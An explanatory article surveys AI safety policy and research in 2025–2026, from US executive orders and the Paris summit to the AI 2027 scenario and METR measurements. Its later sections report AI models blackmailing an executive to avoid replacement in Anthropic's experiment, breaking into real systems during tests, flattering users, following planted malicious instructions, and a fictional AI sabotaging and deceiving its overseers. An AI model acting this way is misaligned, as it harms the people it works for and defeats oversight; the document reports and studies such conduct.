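# AI safety in 2025: the Paris summit, the US policy reversal and California's SB 53

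## January and February 2025: a revoked order, DeepSeek-R1 and the Paris summit

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. It was mostly a research field until about 2023, when governments took it up. Several of them changed course in 2025. The United States dropped the previous administration's policy, the international AI summits shifted their focus from risk towards investment, and California passed the first US state law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models.

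Most of the concern is about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers train such a model by running an enormous number of calculations over a large body of text and other data, and the total number of arithmetic operations is the model's *training compute*. Rule-makers use this number as an imperfect stand-in for capability because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

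The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries that signed its declaration, including the US and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and participants agreed to support an international scientific report. Around the same time, the UK and the US each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests frontier models. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the third summit, in Paris. These frameworks are companies' own rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and acting on the results.

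President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The part that most directly affected frontier developers was section 4.2, which told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to disclose their training plans and their protections against theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what the model does. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to bring out dangerous behaviour. Until the government had written testing standards, that meant any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence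 on real or virtual events, and a model's ability to replicate itself.

The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. A cluster at that limit would take about twelve days at full capacity to reach 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice because real clusters run well below their maximum. Section 4.2 did not require companies to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

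### Two orders in four days

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day. Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), revoked 78 orders and memoranda on subjects from border policy to drug prices, and the AI order takes up a single line in the list. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, and none is specific to AI.

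On 23 January, Trump explained the revocation in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan for this policy. He also told them to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda from Biden's term.

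Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with the first order, on 20 January, as he confirmed in a March letter to the Speaker of the House. Many secondary accounts credit the second order with the revocation. The mistake is easy to make because Trump writes in the second order's opening section that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The distinction matters in practice because the first order immediately removed the basis of the reporting duty, while the second began a slower review of what agencies had already done under Executive Order 14110.

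Part of Biden's approach has since returned in a weaker form. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which expands the government's oversight of frontier models on national security grounds, though companies take part voluntarily. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### DeepSeek-R1

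On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. R1 had open weights, so anyone could download and run it. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the research organisation Epoch AI judged it roughly equal to o1, then the best reasoning model that OpenAI sold. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60.

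Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they trained the model of that name. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. A program compared its final answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions, and a compiler ran its code against prepared tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format. At this stage, they gave it no examples of good reasoning to copy.

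The model produces 16 answers to each question, and the learning algorithm compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns one point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the result is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

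This training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew much longer, and in them it rechecked its steps and tried alternatives. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team called this version R1-Zero. To make R1, they added readable worked examples and further rounds of training, including some for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test.

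The paper also includes a short safety statement, in which Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and concede that users could get around its safeguards to obtain dangerous instructions. Because the weights are public, anyone can train the model further and weaken its protections. Their choice of checkable answers bears on safety too. They avoided using a second model to grade reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, this tends to lead to reward hacking, in which the model produces answers that score well without solving the problem. They leave reward hacking as an open problem for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer.

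Even if DeepSeek had been an American company, R1's training compute would have been far below Biden's reporting threshold. A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. R1's base model has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

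6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶. The reinforcement learning adds little to the total. Epoch AI estimated that its first phase took 6.1 × 10²³ operations, assuming about 65,000 answers per training step. Guo and colleagues report 512 answers per step, so Epoch's estimate looks far too high.

In the threshold's defense, Biden's advisers set it to catch models stronger than any that existed in 2023. But if developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. Biden's order allowed for this by letting the Secretary of Commerce update the figure. California later used the same 10²⁶ threshold in its own law, SB 53.

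### The argument over chip exports

DeepSeek's most discussed figure was the $5.576 million cost of V3's final training, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said explicitly that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but much of the public discussion treated it as the whole cost of catching up with American laboratories. On 27 January the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%, and shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, fell by about 17%.

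Since October 2022 the US government had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and both supporters and critics of that policy took R1 as evidence for their view. Within days, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the critics' case in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). The commentary argues that Chinese engineers learned to train models efficiently because they could not buy more chips, and that once China also makes leading chips of its own, it will have both advantages. It adds that China got around the controls through a black market and rented computers in other countries.

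Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's US competitor Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability was already falling about fourfold a year, which put V3 on the trend or slightly behind it. He also argued that DeepSeek was not especially short of chips. According to press reports he could not confirm, it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation. He expected that AI better than nearly all humans at nearly everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought export controls could stop a purchase that large, even if tens of thousands of chips got through. He also thought cheaper training would not reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training stronger models.

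R1 is weaker evidence about export controls than either side suggested. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a model that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the release provides little evidence of how a tighter rule would work. It also cannot test a claim about millions of chips. The Brookings argument depends on the assumption that DeepSeek's engineers would have been less inventive with more hardware, but if Amodei's fourfold figure is roughly right, American companies with plenty of chips were finding similar savings.

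### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments had agreed on at Bletchley came out at the end of January. Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The UK government provided staff, but the writers had full control of the content, and they recommended no policies.

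The International AI Safety Report sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. Malicious use covers fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable output, bias, and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Systemic risks come from wide adoption and include lost jobs, a research gap between rich and poor countries, dependence on a few companies, environmental damage, and violations of privacy and copyright.

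Policymakers have used the report's *evidence dilemma* more than any of its other ideas. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. Bengio had an example before the report was published. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach. DeepSeek then released R1. Bengio had to add a note at the front saying that AI had gained abilities since the experts assessed the risks.

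Bengio's team tried to close the gap with shorter updates. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November one covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. It focused more narrowly on risks at the frontier, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The US nominated a panel member in 2025 but is not among the countries the 2026 edition names.

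### The Paris summit

France and India chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Bengio's report was meant to inform it. In the report's foreword, the French and British ministers, Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, had written that nobody would adopt the technology without safety.

The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules for burdening American companies. He argued that when large, established firms ask for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the firms. He also said AI should be free of ideological bias, and cautioned other countries against building their systems on the technology of authoritarian states.

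The summit's declaration has little in common with that speech. Its signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation. They announced a platform for public-interest AI with nine founding members, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs. In a short paragraph on safety near the end, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity".

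Press reports of the number of signatories range from 58 to 61, partly because the official texts differ. Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), an English version dated 11 February, numbers 58 states but lists Estonia twice, so it names only 57. It also lists international bodies, companies and research institutes. The French version, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada matches the French version. There are therefore 60 signatories in all, made up of 58 countries, including China, India and the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

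Neither the US nor the UK signed the declaration. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the American delegation did not immediately explain why. The closest thing to an explanation is Vance's speech, in which he complained of too much regulation. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The British government added that it agreed with much of the declaration but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security.

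Critics of the summit thought that the hosts had neglected safety. CSIS reports in *France's AI Action Summit* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the summit's statement, and that Amodei called the event a "missed opportunity". The statement largely supports their criticism. It does not mention loss of control, weapons or cyberattacks, and it omits Bengio's report, although governments had timed the report for the summit. The only scientific panel it names is a separate one at the United Nations.

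The hosts had other priorities. President Emmanuel Macron spoke of AI as a force for progress and announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the European Commission announced a €200 billion initiative. Macron did defend regulation, asking for a "framework of trust" that would protect privacy and creativity and, according to Stieffatre's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, keep AI from becoming a tool of mass control. His co-chair, the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, was concerned that the global South would be left behind, according to *Paris Summit* in The Brussels Times. For a country without frontier developers, access to the technology may well be more pressing, and a summit on frontier risk alone would have offered it little. That is a good reason for a longer agenda, but it does not explain why the part on frontier risk had to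 shrink.

### From Paris to Delhi

Three days after the summit, on 14 February, Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. He also set up a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute continued its work on frontier models and still helps staff Bengio's report. In June, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

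India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, had set out his government's view in a foreword to the second report, tying safety to inclusion and asking for fair access to data and computing power. The four summits have produced declarations, voluntary promises by companies and a regular scientific assessment, but no binding rules.

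## Spring to autumn 2025: AI 2027, misalignment experiments and the call to prohibit superintelligence

In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI slips out of human control before the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine.

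### How the scenario works

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. Each model helps build its successor, so the successor arrives sooner and can do more of the work on the next one. *AI 2027* tracks this speedup with a *research progress multiplier*, the number of weeks that researchers without AI would need to make the algorithmic progress that OpenBrain makes in one week.

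| Date in the scenario | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 writes code under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms every human at AI research | 50 |

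In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Research progress is only four times faster, because experiments need scarce computing power and Agent-3 has poor judgement about which ones to run. OpenBrain therefore uses the copies to build training tasks that teach judgement, and progress speeds up further.

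The multiplier covers algorithms only, meaning methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. The authors attribute about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to additional computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. For June 2027 that gives:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

At 5.5 times the normal speed, which AI 2027 rounds to "about 5x", OpenBrain makes a year's overall progress in nine or ten weeks. AI 2027 forecasts superintelligence in December 2027.

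Agent-4's aims go wrong because training rewards it for succeeding at tasks and for answers that look honest. Outside areas where a computer can check the answer, the graders cannot tell honest answers from convincing ones. Agent-4 comes to care about success and AI progress more than about OpenBrain's rules, and quietly sabotages research that might expose it. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the evidence, which is worrying but inconclusive. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind.

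In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins the government's trust, strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and, in 2030, kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee isolates Agent-4, confirms that it has been lying and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power. AI 2027 presents this ending, which was written second, as a more hopeful branch but does not recommend it as a plan.

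### METR's measure of task length

*AI 2027* based its date for Agent-3 on a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success on a task to the time a person needs for it. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they had tested by March 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, though it was reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

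There are 21 months between March 2025 and December 2026, enough for three doublings:

1 hour × 2^(21/7) = 8 hours

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is five times the projection. *AI 2027* had noted that the horizon was doubling every four months from 2024 onwards, a rate that gives 38 hours.

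AI 2027 also predicted that the trend would keep speeding up, so that by March 2027 AI could do software tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability. That looks unlikely. If the length of tasks AI can do with 50% reliability doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one working year (about 2,000 hours) in mid-2028.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are imprecise. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also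 differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A harder problem for the scenario is that most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, while Agent-4 needs research judgement. METR has started to test such judgement too. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

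### The dispute over the timeline model

The best-known technical criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The authors' forecasting model gave a large weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the total time for all the doublings that will ever happen is:

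4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at an hour or a minute. The assumed curve determines most of the forecast, and METR's data have little effect on it. titotal also found that a curve in the authors' published graph did not come from their model.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms. In July 2025 the authors revised the model, which moved its median back by a year and a half, and in December they replaced the graph. They still thought the curve should bend upwards, since an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have no finite horizon. That is a reason to expect a bend at some point, but not at any particular date. By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were writing of "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from METR's measure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because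 nobody knows what horizon would amount to fully automated coding. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

Their forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029. He brought it forward to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

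### AI as normal technology

Two weeks after *AI 2027*, by coincidence, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread about as gradually. In September they restated the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, partly because so many readers thought they were sceptical of AI's abilities.

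In *AI 2027*, research is the bottleneck, and once AI does the research, the rest of the world changes within months. Narayanan and Kapoor's main premise is that AI has effects only when people use it. Companies must turn a model into a product, users must learn to work with it, and organisations and laws must adapt. There is a limit to how fast each of these can happen. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are well known.

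They therefore cared much less about AI self-improvement, which drives the scenario in *AI 2027*. They thought the field was nowhere near it, and that a model that redesigned itself would still face the same customers, regulators and institutions. In a footnote, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They think AI can far outperform people in only a few tasks, such as chess, where huge amounts of calculation help. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander answered that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit of that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they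 were comparing AI with teams of people who have good tools, including AI.

The disagreement about safety follows from this. OpenBrain fails to control Agent-4 because Agent-4 is much cleverer than its monitors. If no AI can be that much cleverer, developers can limit what a system can do without first getting its aims right, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this needs no scientific breakthrough. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project disputes each of these premises and objects to setting risks aside as speculative or not yet close.

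### What happened in 2026

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. The public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Company leaders, however, were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

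Those results favour Kokotajlo's side on how fast AI improves, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their view holds even if capabilities advance rapidly. Revenue is a better test of their view. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they were earning at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. At least one of them was therefore earning at a rate of $50 billion or more, while *AI 2027* had projected $35 billion for OpenBrain for the whole year. Businesses are buying AI faster than one would expect if adoption were gradual.

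So far this has not shown up in employment. Kapoor and Narayanan cite average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising wages even in jobs that looked easy to automate, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

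Self-improvement matters most because one side bases its forecast on it and the other admits that it could prove them wrong. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, reports that an internal index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast under other assumptions about test difficulty. It adds that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that figure very uncertain.

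1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from this estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was already speeding up progress as much as their scenario had assumed it would five months later. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the group's, had given even odds of that happening before 2029. This is a large revision to rest mainly on one study, part of which METR published only with redactions.

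Google DeepMind, by contrast, found that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. The company's index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The October measurements deserve more weight than a remark in an interview, but they do not refute *AI 2027*, because in that story a single company pulls ahead of the others.

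### Two misalignment experiments

In 2025 researchers produced milder versions of the fictional Agent-4's behaviour in real models. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues described one in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. On eight selected questions about unrelated subjects, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. For instance, it praised the idea of AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

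In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same kind of flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. That model behaved normally, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. The most likely explanation is that the original model learned to act like someone who would deceive a user.

The team chose the eight questions partly because they brought out interesting answers, and the rate was about 6% on a broader set fixed in advance. Other models showed a weaker effect. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred harmless examples could undo the effect, so the problem looks easy to repair if a developer notices it.

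Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). Each model managed email for a fictional firm and had a harmless business goal. It learned from the messages that an executive with conflicting aims planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals alone led to some blackmail, which almost disappeared when the researchers removed both.

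The situation was contrived, since the researchers put the compromising fact in front of the model and closed off most other ways for it to avoid being replaced. They knew of no such case in real use. The model might also have recognised the test and acted as it seemed to require. To check this, Lynch's team sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what it wrote in its reasoning. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming AI more broadly. It compared the field to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied too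 much on anecdotes and too little on controls. The 96% blackmail rate is good evidence that these models could behave this way, but it is a poor guide to how often they would.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company blamed training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval. In November Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

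Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The behaviour is closer to that of Agent-3, which cuts corners to succeed at its tasks, than to that of Agent-4, which plots against its makers.

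### The call for a prohibition

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems and do not design their aims, so an AI could end up with wants far from its makers' intentions. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for survival but left them with a taste for sweet things that now harms their health. They say a superintelligence with such wants would take the resources people need to live, and nobody could learn from the mistake and try again. They want a worldwide halt, with international monitoring of advanced chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on illegal data centres.

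Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, objected that the claim that developers get only one try depends on a sudden jump in AI ability, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. If AI improves gradually, developers can practise on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that practising on an AI too weak to take over cannot show how one strong enough to take over will behave. The two sides disagree about how well lessons from one generation of models apply to the next, which experiments on today's models cannot settle.

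On 22 October the Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration, published a short call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 public figures had signed at the launch. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Prince Harry; Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice; and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

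Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement too vague to turn into policy. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a regulator could not tell in advance whether a particular training run would produce it. Scientists may also be unable to agree that a system is safe before anyone has built it, so a temporary prohibition could become permanent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, replied that the statement was a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared it to the rules for medicines, which require a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it. This would put the burden of proof on developers, but drug regulators can rely on trials, and nobody has yet devised an equivalent for superintelligence.

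Enforcement would need the cooperation of at least the United States and China, and a way to detect cheating. In November 2025 researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute drafted an international agreement that would limit training compute and track advanced chips. Because efficiency gains like DeepSeek's would erode a fixed limit, the draft would also restrict some research into better algorithms. Inspectors would find this research far harder to monitor than a data centre.

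## June to December 2025: Washington and Brussels rewrite their rules

Neither the United States nor the European Union took up the call for a prohibition. In the second half of 2025, the Trump administration wanted fewer rules for AI companies and tried to stop the states from writing their own. The first duties for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act took effect in August, and in November the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the act.

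### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The institute had worked to define the risks of AI systems and advise on reducing them. Its successor would focus more on the potential of commercial AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed in the name of national security.

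CAISI's tasks changed less than Lutnick's language suggests. Under the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it is to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". OpenAI and Anthropic had already made such agreements with the old institute in August 2024, promising it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI stayed inside NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency, and like its predecessor it could not force a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

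CAISI's new tasks were to compare American AI with foreign systems, look for backdoors in the foreign ones, and defend American companies against "burdensome" regulation abroad. Loss of control, one of the main risks in Bengio's report, is not on the list, and the word "demonstrable" makes it easy to leave out.

In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek that September gave some support to both views. It was good publicity for American companies, but it was also a proper security test, which found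 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

The centre has since become weaker. It now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. It also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August Congress began asking why. It still writes guidance, and on 24 November it requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft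 on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do without it.

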